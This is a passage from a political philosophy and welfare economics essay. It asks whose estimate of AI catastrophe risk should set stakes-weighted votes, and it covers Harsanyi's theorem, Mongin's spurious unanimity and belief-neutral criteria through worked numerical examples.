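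At the other extreme, Burri considers the theory that a probability is a person's degree of belief, provided their beliefs are coherent. Coherence requires, for example, that the chances they give to rain and to no rain add up to 100%. Two people with the same evidence could then hold almost any two figures. Burri quotes the philosopher Alan Hájek's complaint that the theory "sanctions opinions that we would normally call ridiculous", and she rejects it as a basis for moral principles about risk. Someone could coherently put the probability of catastrophe at 99.9% because of a dream, and the own-estimate rule would give that person more weight than Ana.

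Burri prefers degrees of belief that respond properly to the evidence, which is close to Brighouse and Fleurbaey's condition that beliefs be reasonably informed. If the own-estimate rule included that condition, officials would have to reject or reduce any estimate that the evidence couldn't support.

Suppose they cap every estimate at a fixed maximum. With a cap of 10%, the ten voters who agree with Ana have a weight of 3 each, and holding back wins by 60 to 57.6. With a cap of 9%, their weight falls to 2.6 each, and proceeding wins by 57.6 to 56. Whoever decides whether the highest reasonable estimate is 9% or 10% would therefore decide the vote.

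Brighouse and Fleurbaey face a similar problem with moral competence, the ability to recognise and promote one's own and others' interests. They would allow unequal treatment only on grounds that officials can defend in public, a condition they take from the philosopher David Estlund. Age is an acceptable test for children because most children mature at similar ages and nobody is ashamed of being young. Everyone above the age threshold counts equally, because publicly finding an adult less competent would be a serious insult. It is hard to think of a test for beliefs about AI as easy to defend as age.

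Relying on evidence doesn't guarantee a single estimate either, because people have different evidence. An engineer who has seen a company's unpublished safety tests and a teacher who follows the news could both reason perfectly and still reach very different estimates. But a stake is a fact about how a decision affects someone's interests, and it would be strange if the teacher had less at stake because nobody had shown her the tests. That is a reason to measure everyone's stake using all the evidence a society can gather, and so to use a common estimate.

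### Experts who set everyone's weight

Experts seem the obvious people to estimate the probability of catastrophe. Using their estimate for everyone would also treat equal losses equally. If Ana and Ben would each lose 40 years in a catastrophe, it is hard to see why Ana's loss should count for more. The political philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that equal consideration of interests supports equal power, while Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that it supports power in proportion to people's stakes. Someone on either side could still object to counting the same loss more heavily for one person than for another.

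John Stuart Mill proposed giving every educated person several votes because he thought educated people understood the issues better and could judge them more impartially. The traditional objection to giving experts more voting power is a response to this proposal. Brighouse and Fleurbaey call the proposal unacceptable, although they favour unequal votes themselves. Technical knowledge helps someone judge whether a policy will achieve its aims, but it doesn't necessarily help them understand other people's interests or make them keener to promote those interests.

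Some democratic theorists allow for expert influence as long as it comes from persuasion. If an expert gives good reasons in public and voters accept them after reflection, the view is their own by the time they vote. Influence that comes from fame or manipulation doesn't meet this standard.

The case against Mill doesn't strictly apply to the expert-estimate rule, which gives experts no extra votes. The experts' estimate can still determine who has power, as it did with the ten patients. Brighouse and Fleurbaey don't discuss this influence, but it looks illegitimate by their standard because voters never get to accept or reject the experts' reasons before the weights take effect.

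In a footnote, they allow an exception to their view of experts. If all the voters have the same interests and differ only in what they know, it may be acceptable to give more power to the better informed. They cite work on such committees by Ruth Ben-Yashar and Shmuel Nitzan. In the simplest case, members make mistakes independently, both kinds of mistake are equally bad, and neither option looks better at the outset. The committee then has the best chance of being right if a member who is right with probability q has a weight of

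log(q ÷ (1 − q))

so that someone who is right 90% of the time has more than five times the weight of someone who is right 60% of the time.

The expert-estimate rule gives experts influence in the wrong cases. The argument against giving them extra power is weakest when voters have the same interests, as the original 100 do. Yet the rule gives experts no power in that example, because the common estimate cancels out. It gives them power only when some people have more to gain or lose than others. People's interests can then conflict, and Brighouse and Fleurbaey think experts should rely on persuasion when interests conflict.

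It is also unclear how far people should defer to experts about risk. In *Environmental Risk and Democratic Process* (1989), Fiorino, then an adviser at the US Environmental Protection Agency, noted that research had found fundamental differences in how lay people and experts perceive risk. He thought every attempt to take the politics out of regulatory science seemed only to widen the political debate.

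Fiorino discusses a study by Nelkin of disputes over a nuclear power plant in upstate New York and a new runway at Boston's airport. Experts disagreed in both cases, and their disagreement led to more political activity. People's trust in an expert depended less on the expert's competence than on which side the expert supported. He adds that what counts as a technical consensus is a political question. If the same happened with AI, Ana and Ben would each want a panel of experts who shared their view, and whoever appointed the panel would have a good deal of control over the weights.

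Lay people and experts may disagree about risk partly because they mean different things by it. Someone may call a nuclear plant riskier than an engineer does without thinking that an accident is more likely. She may think that an accident would do more harm than the number of deaths reflects, or that the company has no right to expose people who never agreed to it. The harm belongs in her loss, L, and the lack of consent is a complaint about the procedure, so a better estimate of p would not resolve either concern.

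A supporter of the expert-estimate rule could meet some of these objections by having ordinary citizens choose the estimate after hearing from experts. Fiorino describes a proposal of this kind by a scholar named Brooks, who thought such technical disputes involve values too deeply for experts to settle alone. Brooks suggested lay juries or citizens' commissions, whose members would have time to question the experts and some protection from lobbyists. The experts would then have to persuade these citizens, but most voters' weights would still depend on an estimate they had not accepted themselves.

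In *Democratising Risk*, a critique of research on human extinction, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that involving more people would also make judgments about risk more accurate. They rely on Hong and Page's finding that a diverse group of problem-solvers can do better than a less diverse group of individually more able members. This finding supports their argument less than it might seem to, because in Hong and Page's model everyone can recognise a better solution once somebody finds it, but nobody can check a probability of catastrophe in this way.

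### What a neutral estimate would have to be

If Ana and Ben reject each other's figures and neither trusts the panel, it seems fair to look for an estimate that both could accept. John Rawls gave the best-known defence of this approach in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He argued that citizens should settle fundamental political questions by appealing to reasons that others could reasonably accept, and should rely on science only where it is not controversial.

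That excludes Ana's estimate, Ben's estimate and any panel's estimate that other specialists dispute. Perhaps the only uncontroversial claim is that catastrophe is neither impossible nor certain, which is too vague to help much in calculating weights. Suppose officials use the whole range from 0.1% to 50% in the example with ten patients. A healthy person could then gain up to 0.96 years or lose up to 19, so their stake could be anywhere from 0 to 19, and a patient's could be anywhere from 0 to 15. Officials couldn't tell which group had more at stake. The belief-neutral criterion, which ranks one option above another only if it is better under every probability in the range, would not help them choose between proceeding and holding back.

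Burri gives a reason to doubt that more research will supply the missing precision. She argues that conscientious people will usually notice factors that affect a risk but that they can't quantify. Someone might know how often the average dog walker causes an accident, but not how to adjust that figure for her own dog, habits and street. If the permissibility of a walk depended on its exact risk, it would often be indeterminate. By the same reasoning, people's weights would often be indeterminate if they depended on an exact probability of catastrophe. The problem is worse for AI because there is no average figure to adjust.

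Lagerspetz's objection that people often disagree about the size of a decision's effects is part of a broader one. Schemes that weight votes by stakes also assume that people already know what the issues are and whose interests they affect, and that they agree on a fair way to balance those interests. In his view, the schemes therefore assume that "the most important divisive problems in politics have already been solved".

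He also describes governments that did weight votes by stakes. In Swedish and Finnish local elections, people once had between 1 and 100 votes, depending on how much tax they paid. Prussia divided its voters into three classes by the taxes they paid, and each class chose a third of the electors who picked the deputies. The two upper classes, with between 13% and 20% of adult men, could dominate the country's politics. Defenders of such systems argued that public decisions affected the rich more. Lagerspetz grants that this reasoning was consistent, but he calls the systems instruments of class domination. Tax was not an absurd measure of stakes, since people who pay more tax do have more money at stake in how the government spends it, but it was the measure that suited the people in power.

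Brighouse and Fleurbaey would reply that proportionality is a general guideline and doesn't need exact measurements. They care that people with more at stake have more power. This is a good reply when everyone can see who has more at stake, as with renters facing eviction or people who live next to a planned data centre. It doesn't help when who has more at stake depends on the disputed probability, as it does for the patients and the healthy voters.

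Even the choice of what to estimate can favour one side. Cremer and Kemp argue that researchers who try to define existential risk neutrally may hide their values instead of removing them. Bostrom's definition, for example, covers both human extinction and a future in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. Under that definition, never building advanced AI could itself be a catastrophe. A formula that subtracts an expected loss for proceeding but not for holding back therefore rules out Bostrom's view from the start.

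Cremer and Kemp accept that most people would agree that extinction is bad, so this problem is less serious if the estimate covers extinction alone. The problem returns if officials include "comparable" losses, because people disagree about what is comparable. A single number may not show whether it covers extinction alone or other losses too. For example, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, and journalists have repeatedly reported this as the chance of extinction.

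AlgorithmWatch's *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* objects even to the focus on extinction, which it calls an "illusion of neutrality". The focus looks impartial because almost everyone agrees that extinction would be terrible, but it draws attention away from harms that are more immediate and harder to measure. Much of this criticism concerns arguments that multiply a small probability by an enormous number of future people, which a vote weighted by living voters' stakes doesn't do.

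But some of AlgorithmWatch's criticism applies to voting weights. Suppose ten of the original 100 voters would lose their jobs if the developer proceeds, and that this would be as bad for each of them as losing 3 years of life. If the official estimate is 0.1%, proceeding leaves each of them 2.04 years worse off. An official who counts only years of life would record a gain of 0.96 years and give each of them less than half the weight they should have, and no choice of p, however neutral, would correct that omission.

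### Whether equal votes are neutral

Equal votes require no estimate. Lagerspetz cites the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who argues that people widely accept majority rule because it is "mechanical", in that counting votes requires no judgment about the matter in dispute. If it did, people would have to repeat the original argument to apply the procedure. Ana and Ben can agree on who won a simple majority vote even if they disagree about everything else to do with AI.

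Other philosophers defend equal votes as part of treating people as equals. Bengtson (2020), in *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism*, quotes Niko Kolodny's view that if a procedure gives anyone a say, it should give everyone an equal say. Elizabeth Anderson takes a similar position. On this view, a person with two votes has a kind of authority over a person with one. Bengtson replies that people can still relate as equals if the weights reflect their stakes, and that unequal votes may sometimes be more just. He distinguishes several ways people can be equals, including in moral standing and in epistemic standing, which is their status as people who know things.

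Bengtson's reply is more convincing for a road than for AI. If Ana has extra weight because she lives beside a planned road, that implies no judgment about Ben. Under the own-estimate rule, she has extra weight because of a belief that Ben rejects. Under the expert-estimate rule, only the panel's belief affects anyone's weight, which is a clear inequality in epistemic standing, even if there are good reasons for it.

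Equal votes are neutral in a sense that the mathematician Kenneth May made precise in 1952. He proved that, with two options, simple majority rule is the only method that always gives a result (possibly a tie), treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and ensures that if an option is winning or tied and a voter switches to it, that option wins. But May considered only methods based solely on which option each person supports, so his theorem doesn't establish whether a fair method should also take account of how much people stand to lose.

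Equal votes are not neutral in their effects. The outcome depends on the median estimate rather than the mean, so the 100 voters would launch the system, and Ana could fairly say that the choice of equal votes had favoured Ben.

Equal voting also rests on the assumption that citizens are equally affected by their government's decisions. Lagerspetz says this is a normative supposition about how citizens should treat one another, not an observation about causes and effects. A law about conscripts may have no effect on a middle-aged academic, but it still concerns him as a citizen because the government acts in his name. Extinction would affect everyone roughly equally in the causal sense too, so equal votes are easier to defend here than on most issues, unless some people stand to gain much more from AI than others.

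The defence from shared citizenship applies only within a country, but an AI catastrophe would also affect people outside it. Even a mechanical procedure needs a list of voters, and if only people whom the decision will probably affect may vote, somebody has to estimate each person's probability of being affected before the count begins. Cremer and Kemp favour equal decision-making power combined with public deliberation, and suggest assemblies in which citizens from around the world could discuss the futures they want. This would be fairer to people outside the developer's country, but somebody would still have to set up the assemblies and give them power over the developer.

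### Who chooses the rule

Lagerspetz points out that people can't decide who is entitled to vote by holding a vote, because they would first have to decide who could take part in that vote, and so on without end. The same difficulty arises over whose estimate to use.

Suppose the 100 voters first vote on whether to use the own-estimate rule or a common estimate. Everyone knows that the own-estimate rule leads to holding back and a common estimate leads to proceeding, so the sixty who want to proceed support a common estimate and the other forty support the own-estimate rule. If everyone has an equal vote on this question, the common estimate wins by 60 to 40. If officials weight the votes by people's own estimates, the own-estimate rule wins by 220 to 57.6, because each person has as much at stake in the choice of rule as in the launch itself. Each rule therefore wins when it is used to decide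 the vote, and a further vote on how to hold this one would end the same way.

Angell and Huseby think that some individual rights and liberties should not be subject to democratic decisions, and someone could say the same about voting weights. But people disagree about whether votes should follow stakes, just as they disagree about distributive justice. If it is wrong to settle a dispute about justice by building one answer into the weights, it is hard to see why it would be right to settle the dispute about stakes that way.

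In practice, a society can start from the procedure it already has. In a democracy that is usually equal votes, and Lagerspetz reports that no democratic state in the twentieth century peacefully returned to a less equal system. Citizens with equal votes could still adopt unequal weights for particular decisions, much as a national parliament can leave local matters to the towns they affect. The sixty voters who want to proceed would have no reason to agree to this if they were thinking only about the launch.

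They might agree if the rule covered many future decisions. Ben isn't worried about AI, but he might one day be in a minority terrified of an engineered virus or a reactor near his home. Under the own-estimate rule, he would lose this vote but might be protected in a later one. Whether the rule is worth accepting depends on how often such fears turn out to be justified and whether different people are afraid each time. If the same ten people feared every new technology, the other 90 would in effect be giving them a permanent veto.

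## What welfare economics says about combining conflicting probabilities

Welfare economics is the study of which policies leave people better off. A dispute like Ana and Ben's arises there too, because a government valuing a safety measure has to choose between the risk people fear and the risk experts estimate.

### A town afraid of its water

The best-known example is a thought experiment in Portney's *Trouble in Happyville* (1992). The drinking water in Happyville, a community of 1,000 adults, contains a natural contaminant. Every resident thinks it may be causing the town's high cancer rate and would willingly pay $1,000 a year to remove it. The world's ten best risk assessors, several of whom work for a group that campaigns against environmental cancer, find no sign that the substance causes cancer, even at much higher doses. The town's director of environmental protection has explained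 this repeatedly and well, but the residents distrust officials and are still frightened. Portney asked his readers whether removing the contaminant would be worth $1 million a year, nothing, or something in between.

Economists generally measure a benefit by what people will pay for it, which here is $1 million. If the experts are right, the residents would be paying for protection against a danger that doesn't exist.

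The choice of estimate can also move influence from one town to another. Suppose the treatment system would cost each resident $400 a year, and would cost the same for each of 1,200 people in a neighbouring town, who would get nothing from it. By their own estimates, each resident has a net gain of $600 and each neighbour loses $400, so the residents win a stakes-weighted vote by 600,000 to 480,000. By the experts' estimate, everyone in both towns loses $400, so all the votes have equal weight and the neighbours win by 1,200 to 1,000.

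Portney's second question also concerns who pays. If a company had caused the contamination and the residents sued, would someone who answered $1 million to the first question make the company pay $1 million a year in damages, even though no expert could find any evidence of harm? It seems easier to let frightened people spend their own money than to make someone else pay for their fear. Own-estimate voting weights are more like the lawsuit, because Ana's extra influence reduces Ben's.

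Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Regulation in Happyville*, compare a well-meaning "populist" director, who maximises welfare according to the citizens' beliefs, with an equally well-meaning "paternalistic" one, who uses his own. The populist invests in cleaning the water. The paternalist may do so too, because he has to allow for how citizens respond to regulation. Suppose each resident would otherwise spend $700 a year on bottled water. A treatment system that cost each of them $400 would save them $300, even if the tap water had always been safe. An official who applied an expert estimate to AI would likewise have to count the harm done by people's fear, such as Ana's years of dread.

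There is a serious case for the populist. Law & Liberty's *Can Behavioral Economics Justify the Unbound Regulator?* quotes Dudley and Mannix, who think a cost-benefit analysis should report what consumers think, not what a regulator thinks they should think. They point out that governments don't change election results on the theory that voters are irrational. Regulators also make mistakes. Brookings' *Behavioral public choice* gives the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, which emphasizes a drug's possible harms over its possible benefits, and so delays drugs that could do a lot of good.

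The comparison with elections, like the patient's right to refuse an operation, supports letting Ana vote as she likes but not giving her a heavier vote. It is also somewhat unclear what willingness to pay measures. *The Perception and Excessive Valuation of Small, Publicized Drinking Water Risks* reports a survey about real contaminants, including a herbicide and traces of prescription drugs. People offered inordinately large sums to reduce these risks, even when they weren't sure they were exposed.

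### When everyone accepts the same probabilities

Everyone in Happyville shares the same fear. With AI, members of the public also disagree with one another, so an official who wants to respect their beliefs has to combine them.

The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1955 how to combine people's interests when they agree about the probabilities. His theorem has three premises. Each person ranks risky options by expected utility, which means multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. An impartial observer, who ranks the options on behalf of society, does the same. And the observer follows the Pareto principle, according to which society should prefer one option to another if everyone in it does. It follows that the observer's utility must be a weighted sum of everybody's utilities:

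W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ

Here Uᵢ is the value that person i puts on an outcome and aᵢ is the weight of that person's welfare. The result is striking because none of the premises involves adding people's welfare together. It gives some support to the kind of sum that stakes-weighted voting is meant to maximise, although the theorem doesn't determine the weights. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, extend it to people who are unsure of their own tastes, but everyone in their model still accepts the same probabilities.

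### When they don't

Hylland and Zeckhauser in 1979, and Philippe Mongin in the 1990s, asked what happens when people have their own probabilities as well as their own values, and found that the premises conflict. According to Mongin's *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (written in 1997, published in 2015), the outcome depends on which version of the Pareto principle the observer follows. The weak version applies only when everyone strictly prefers the same option, and it forces the observer to adopt one person's probabilities or one person's values regardless of what everyone else thinks, which economists call dictatorship. The strong version also applies when some people prefer an option and the rest are indifferent, and no observer can satisfy it.

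Two proposals, each affecting only one person, show why. Suppose auditors are about to inspect an AI system for a dangerous flaw. Ana thinks there is a 50% chance they will find one, and Ben thinks the chance is 0.1%. The first proposal would give Ana 3 units of welfare if they find a flaw and take away 1 if they don't. Ana expects to gain 1 unit and Ben is indifferent, so the observer has to approve. But only Ana's welfare is at stake, so an observer who uses expected utility will approve only if they think the chance of the auditors finding a flaw is above 25%.

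The second proposal would give Ben 1 unit if the auditors find no flaw and take away 500 if they find one. Ben expects to gain about half a unit and Ana is indifferent, so the observer has to approve this proposal as well. Approving it makes sense only if the chance of a flaw is below 1 in 501, or about 0.2%, while approving the first makes sense only if the chance is above 25%, so no single probability justifies both. The observer could avoid this conflict by giving Ana's welfare no weight, which would make the first proposal irrelevant, but then everything depends on Ben's beliefs.

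Ana and Ben disagree greatly, but a small disagreement would lead to the same result. With suitable payoffs, proposals that affect only one of them can force the observer's probability to equal that person's exactly.

### What each rule gives up

The theorem explains why none of the three rules seems entirely satisfactory. An official can respect every unanimous preference or act on one consistent set of probabilities, but can't always do both without ignoring somebody.

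The own-estimate rule respects unanimous preferences. If everyone expects to gain from an option, the sum of their expected gains is positive and the option wins. But the rule has no single probability behind its decisions. This was hard to see in the example of the 100 voters because everyone would have lost the same 40 years, so the rule led to the same decision as their mean estimate of 6.56%.

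Suppose instead that Ana and Ben vote on two different uses of one AI system, and the same flaw would do harm in both. In the first use, the flaw would cost Ana 40 years of life and Ben 10. Their expected losses add up to the same total that a 40% chance of a flaw would give. In the second use, the flaw would cost Ana 10 years and Ben 40, and the total is what a chance of about 10% would give. Officials who followed the rule would therefore treat the same system as four times as dangerous in the first vote as in the second.

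An official who acts directly on a common estimate makes decisions that are consistent with each other, but she may have to overrule everybody, as a strict paternalist might in Happyville.

Weighting votes by a common estimate, while people vote on their own beliefs, combines the two approaches. A unanimous vote always wins, so the procedure satisfies the Pareto principle. But the winning option may be worse for every voter by the common estimate, as it was for the five voters in the earlier example, so the procedure loses the consistency that made a common estimate attractive.

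Mongin reports that most economists who write about this conflict would keep consistency and give up the Pareto principle. They usually argue that a rational society must act on consistent probabilities. He thinks this argument needs more defence than it gets, because it isn't obvious that society's preferences must meet the same standards as one person's. He prefers to argue directly that some unanimous preferences deserve no deference.

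### Agreement for contradictory reasons

Mongin imagines a poor country with a rich, fast-growing neighbour across the river. An international organisation offers to pay for a bridge. Some of the people expect it to bring a flood of foreign goods and customs that will sweep away a way of life they consider backward, and they welcome this. The others love the old ways and expect the bridge only to make life a little more convenient, because they think the country is too small to interest foreign businesses. Everyone wants the bridge, but Mongin thinks the organisation shouldn't treat their agreement as a reason to build it.

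He calls this spurious unanimity. He argues that an observer needs a reason to rank one option above another, and that a bare preference is not a reason. The only reasons available are people's reasons for their preferences, which in this case contradict each other. The observer therefore has no reason to endorse or oppose the shared preference.

The same thing can happen whenever two people disagree about both facts and values. Suppose one person wants a sum of money to go to a hospital and another wants it to go to a school. They can agree to give it to the hospital if some event E happens and to the school if it doesn't, or they can agree to do the reverse. Each person prefers the first arrangement if this product is positive:

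[P(E) − P(not E)] × [U(hospital) − U(school)]

The product is positive for someone who thinks E is likely and prefers the hospital, because both terms are positive. It is also positive for someone who thinks E is unlikely and prefers the school, because both terms are negative. Both sign the agreement, each expecting to get the money.

Such cases are not rare. Mongin shows that if two people's probabilities differ at all, and they rank even one pair of outcomes in opposite ways, there are infinitely many options on which they will agree for opposite reasons. Suppose one person thinks the chance of a flaw is 5%, the other thinks it is 4%, and they spin a wheel with a 47.6% chance of red if there is no flaw. The first person thinks "flaw or red" has a 50.2% chance, and the second thinks it has a 49.7% chance. Their one-point disagreement about the flaw is enough to make them disagree about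 whether "flaw or red" is more likely than not, and they could use that second disagreement to settle the dispute over the hospital.

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives a starker example, in which two men are eager to fight a duel because each expects to win. Suppose each puts his chance of winning at 90%, and that winning adds 10 units of welfare and losing subtracts 40. Each expects to gain 5, so the own-estimate rule gives the duel a total of +10. But only one of them can win, so the real total is 10 − 40, or −30, whoever wins. An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, gives the similar case of two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident.

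### Racing to build AI

People could agree to build advanced AI for contradictory reasons too. Suppose a country has to choose between racing to build a powerful system before a rival does and proposing a pause, and all its citizens want to race. Half of them think AI is safe whoever builds it and that their own developers' precautions are mostly for show. The other half think AI will kill everyone unless their country builds it, because only their country's precautions work.

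Suppose that if AI is safe, racing gives everyone 1 more year of life than pausing. If AI is deadly without good precautions, pausing still leaves a 10% chance that the rival builds it and everyone loses 40 years, an expected loss of 4 years. In that case, racing is harmless if the country's own precautions work and fatal if they don't. The table shows how many years each citizen would gain or lose by racing instead of pausing.

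| | Own side's precautions work | Own side's precautions don't work |
|---|---|---|
| AI is safe whoever builds it | +1 | +1 |
| AI is deadly without good precautions | +4 | −36 |

The first half of the population expects to gain 1 year from racing, and the second half expects to gain 4. But if the second half is right about the danger and the first half is right about the precautions, racing is the worst thing the country could do. No one votes against racing, since no one holds both of those beliefs.

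Officials combining these beliefs would get different answers depending on the method. If they averaged the two groups' complete pictures of the world, they would expect everyone to gain 2.5 years from racing. If they instead averaged the answers to each question separately, they would get a 50% chance that AI is deadly without good precautions and a 50% chance that the country's own precautions work. If they then treated the two questions as independent, they would expect everyone to lose 7.5 years from racing.

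A government still may not ignore a unanimous vote. Mongin separates the Pareto principle from democratic sovereignty, the idea that political decisions are legitimate only if they come from the people. A unanimous vote can make a decision legitimate even if it is a poor guide to what would benefit people. He also separates preference from welfare, since a smoker may prefer to keep smoking even though quitting would be better for him. Because a vote expresses a preference and a weight is supposed to measure welfare, a citizen's vote to race can be legitimate even if her own estimate is the wrong basis for her weight.

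### Counting agreement only when beliefs agree

One repair is to respect unanimous preferences only when people also agree about the relevant probabilities. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler developed this idea in a paper that *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (2022) calls a landmark. They proved that, under this restricted Pareto principle, society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities and its probability is a weighted average of individual probabilities, with no need for a dictator.

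This supports one form of the neutral-estimate rule, though economists dispute whether an ordinary weighted average is the right way to pool beliefs (see Yang 2024, *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*). If society gave all 100 voters' beliefs equal weight, it would use 6.56% and hold back. But the theorem doesn't require equal weights, so somebody would still have to decide how much each person's belief counts. If the beliefs of the ten people who agree with Ana counted for a tenth as much as anyone else's, the average would be about 2.3%, just below the break-even point of 2.5%, and society would proceed.

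Mongin considered a similar restriction and found that it has a problem when people agree only because each lacks information that someone else has. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) calls this "complementary ignorance", a term it credits to Mongin and Pivato. In Mongin's example, people draw balls from an urn, but the same reasoning applies to a safety test.

Suppose an AI system will kill everyone if two safeguards both fail, and each has an independent 10% chance of being broken. Two engineers each test a different safeguard and find it broken. Neither knows the other's result, so both put the risk of catastrophe at 10%. If a launch without catastrophe would give everyone 5 more years, both expect a net gain of 1 year and favour launching. They have the same values and probability estimates, so the restricted principle requires society to agree with them. But an observer who knows how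 the tests work can infer from the two reports of 10% that both safeguards are broken. The true risk is therefore 100%, while any average of the engineers' estimates is 10%.

The problem disappears if the engineers tell each other their estimates, because each can then work out what the other found. This supports letting experts see each other's answers before anyone combines them, as a Delphi survey does. But Mongin suspected that no fixed number of rounds would be enough in every case.

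### Ruling out bets

Another repair distinguishes trade based on different tastes from trade based on different beliefs. A person who likes apples and a person who likes pears can trade and both end up better off. Two people who trade shares because they disagree about whether the price will rise can't both be right. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, argue that the first kind of trade deserves more respect because beliefs, unlike tastes, can be wrong.

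Their test, called no-betting Pareto dominance, requires that everyone prefer the option given their own beliefs, and that there be at least one single set of probabilities under which everyone would still prefer it. Nobody has to believe those probabilities. The duel fails the test because no single probability makes it worthwhile for both men. The first gains only if his chance of winning is above 80%, and the second gains only if that chance is below 20%. Gilboa and Samuelson later argue in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the definition may be too narrow for people who don't reason with exact probabilities.

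The race to build AI easily passes this test, because one set of beliefs under which everyone expects to gain is enough, and everyone would expect to gain a year if they shared the first group's beliefs. The test can identify bets, in which one person wins what another loses. But everyone loses together if the race ends in extinction, and a single optimistic belief makes the race look good for all of them.

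### Requiring an option to be better under every belief

Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong proposed a more demanding test, the belief-neutral criterion, in a 2014 study of financial markets. Nakada, Nitzan and Ui (2025), in *Robust Voting under Uncertainty*, describe it as efficiency under every belief in the "convex hull" of people's beliefs, which contains each person's belief and every weighted average of them. An official who uses this test doesn't have to decide who is right.

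The criterion gives a clear answer about the duel when "better" means higher total welfare. The two men together lose 30 units whatever their chances of winning, so the duel is worse under every belief.

The 100 voters' beliefs range from 0.1% to 50%. If the group proceeds, it gains a total of 96 years at 0.1% and loses 1,900 years at 50%. The total changes sign at 2.5%, which is within that range, so the criterion ranks neither option above the other. This is true whether "better" means better in total or better for each person, because everyone in the example has the same gain and the same loss.

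With a loss of 40 years, proceeding is better under every belief only if it gives each person more than 20 years, and holding back is better under every belief only if proceeding gives each person less than 0.04 years. For any gain in between, officials need some other way to decide. Adding a person with an unusual view can widen this range. If one voter were certain of catastrophe, proceeding would have to give each person more than 40 years to be better under every belief, even if the other 99 voters agreed with Ben.

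The criterion is more useful for choosing between ways of proceeding. Suppose a safety test would delay the launch by a few days, losing 0.01 years per person, and everyone agrees that it would halve the risk. The test prevents an expected loss of 0.02 years per person according to Ben, twice the loss from the delay, and 10 years according to Ana. Launching with the test is better than launching without it at every probability from 0.1% to 50%, so an official can require the test without deciding who is right. This works only because Ana and Ben agree about what the test would do. If Ben thought it would reduce the risk by only a tenth, he would expect the delay to lose more years than the test saved.

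The race to build AI passes even this test. Every weighted average of the two groups' beliefs gives an expected gain of between 1 and 4 years, because neither group believes in the combination that makes racing fatal, and averaging their full sets of beliefs can't introduce it. Officials would notice the danger only if they included beliefs that nobody holds or considered the two questions separately.

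### People who have a range of estimates

So far Ana and Ben have each had an exact figure, but many people would give a range if asked for the probability of catastrophe. That might seem to make agreement easier, and *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) describes a 2016 result by Danan and colleagues that gives this idea some support. Suppose each person prefers one option to another only if it is at least as good under every probability they find plausible. Society can then follow the Pareto principle and give weight to everyone's interests as long as at least one probability is plausible to all of them. If Ana's range were 5% to 60% and Ben's were 0.01% to 6%, the ranges would overlap between 5% and 6%, which would be enough.

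A result in Nakamura's *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2026) makes this much less encouraging. Nakamura lets people find some probabilities more plausible than others, which is surely more realistic than treating all probabilities within a range alike. People must then share a probability that each of them finds most plausible. Suppose two people both accept anything from 1% to 10% as possible, but one finds 4% most plausible and the other 5%. A society that follows the Pareto principle has to give one of them no weight. People who disagree about AI as much as Ana and Ben do have little chance of meeting this condition, and even specialists who broadly agree would probably fail it.

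Probability ranges can also create new spurious agreement. In an example from Kurata and Nakamura, two politicians with opposite ideologies consider a reform with two possible outcomes. In one, the first politician gains 30 units and the second loses 70. In the other, the gains and losses are reversed. Both think the chance of the first outcome is somewhere between 20% and 80%. Neither judges the status quo to be at least as good as the reform, because the reform benefits each of them at some probability in that range. Yet their combined loss is 40 units in either outcome. Kurata and Nakamura prove that a society that always respects this sort of agreement must ignore some people's tastes, in most cases all but one person's, even if everyone has the same range of beliefs.

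They therefore respect it only when people want the same outcomes. Suppose the reform would give each politician 30 units if it succeeds and take 70 from each if it fails, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of success is at least 70%. The first politician puts that chance between 60% and 80%, and the second puts it between 20% and 30%, so neither is willing to call the reform at least as good as the status quo. Under the rules that Danan and colleagues describe, society could still adopt 80% as its only estimate and approve the reform. Kurata and Nakamura rule this out by requiring society to take account of every combination of the two politicians' estimates, including 60% with 30%.

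Applied to AI, this would stop a government from justifying a launch by citing the lowest risk anyone finds plausible when even the person who mentioned that figure wouldn't endorse the launch. It would not settle the choice between Ana and Ben if each of them is sure.

### Choosing a voting rule

Spurious unanimity can also affect the choice of a voting rule. Nakada and colleagues imagine a group deciding whether an amendment should need a two-thirds majority. Some members want the amendment to pass and the others want it to fail, but members on both sides believe that more than two-thirds of the group agree with them. They all support the two-thirds rule because they expect to win under it.

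One proposed minimum standard for voting rules doesn't depend on such beliefs. A person's "responsiveness" is the probability that the result of a vote matches what that person wants. A rule is robust if, under every probability distribution of preferences that officials consider possible, at least one person's responsiveness is above one-half. If a rule isn't robust, then under some distribution everyone would do at least as well if officials announced the opposite of every result.

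When officials can't exclude any distribution, only weighted majority rules that never produce a tie meet the standard. These rules meet it because the people on the winning side always have more than half of the total weight. The weighted average of everyone's responsiveness is therefore always above one-half, so at least one person's must be too.

This favors stakes-weighting in general, but it doesn't help to choose between the own-estimate, expert-estimate and neutral-estimate rules, because any fixed set of weights is acceptable as long as none is negative and no tie is possible.

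It does count against replacing personal weights with a supermajority rule, such as the 85% requirement that gave the same result as own-estimate weighting for the 100 voters. Suppose a randomly chosen 80 of the 100 voters support each new proposal. Every proposal fails, so each person gets their way only 20% of the time, whereas reversing every result would raise that to 80%.

However, responsiveness measures how often people get what they want, and it treats every vote as equally important. Someone who loses 80 votes about minor matters and wins the one her life depends on has a responsiveness of about 1%, but she might reasonably prefer that to winning the 80 and losing the one.

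## What surveys show about who believes what, and who would gain influence

The 100 voters, including Ana and Ben, are hypothetical. Surveys of AI researchers and the public make it possible to work out how much influence real people would gain or lose if votes were weighted by stakes, although most surveys don't collect the number needed for this calculation.

### Researchers' estimates

The largest surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which has run them since 2016. The latest, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, was published in September 2026, but its answers date from December 2024.

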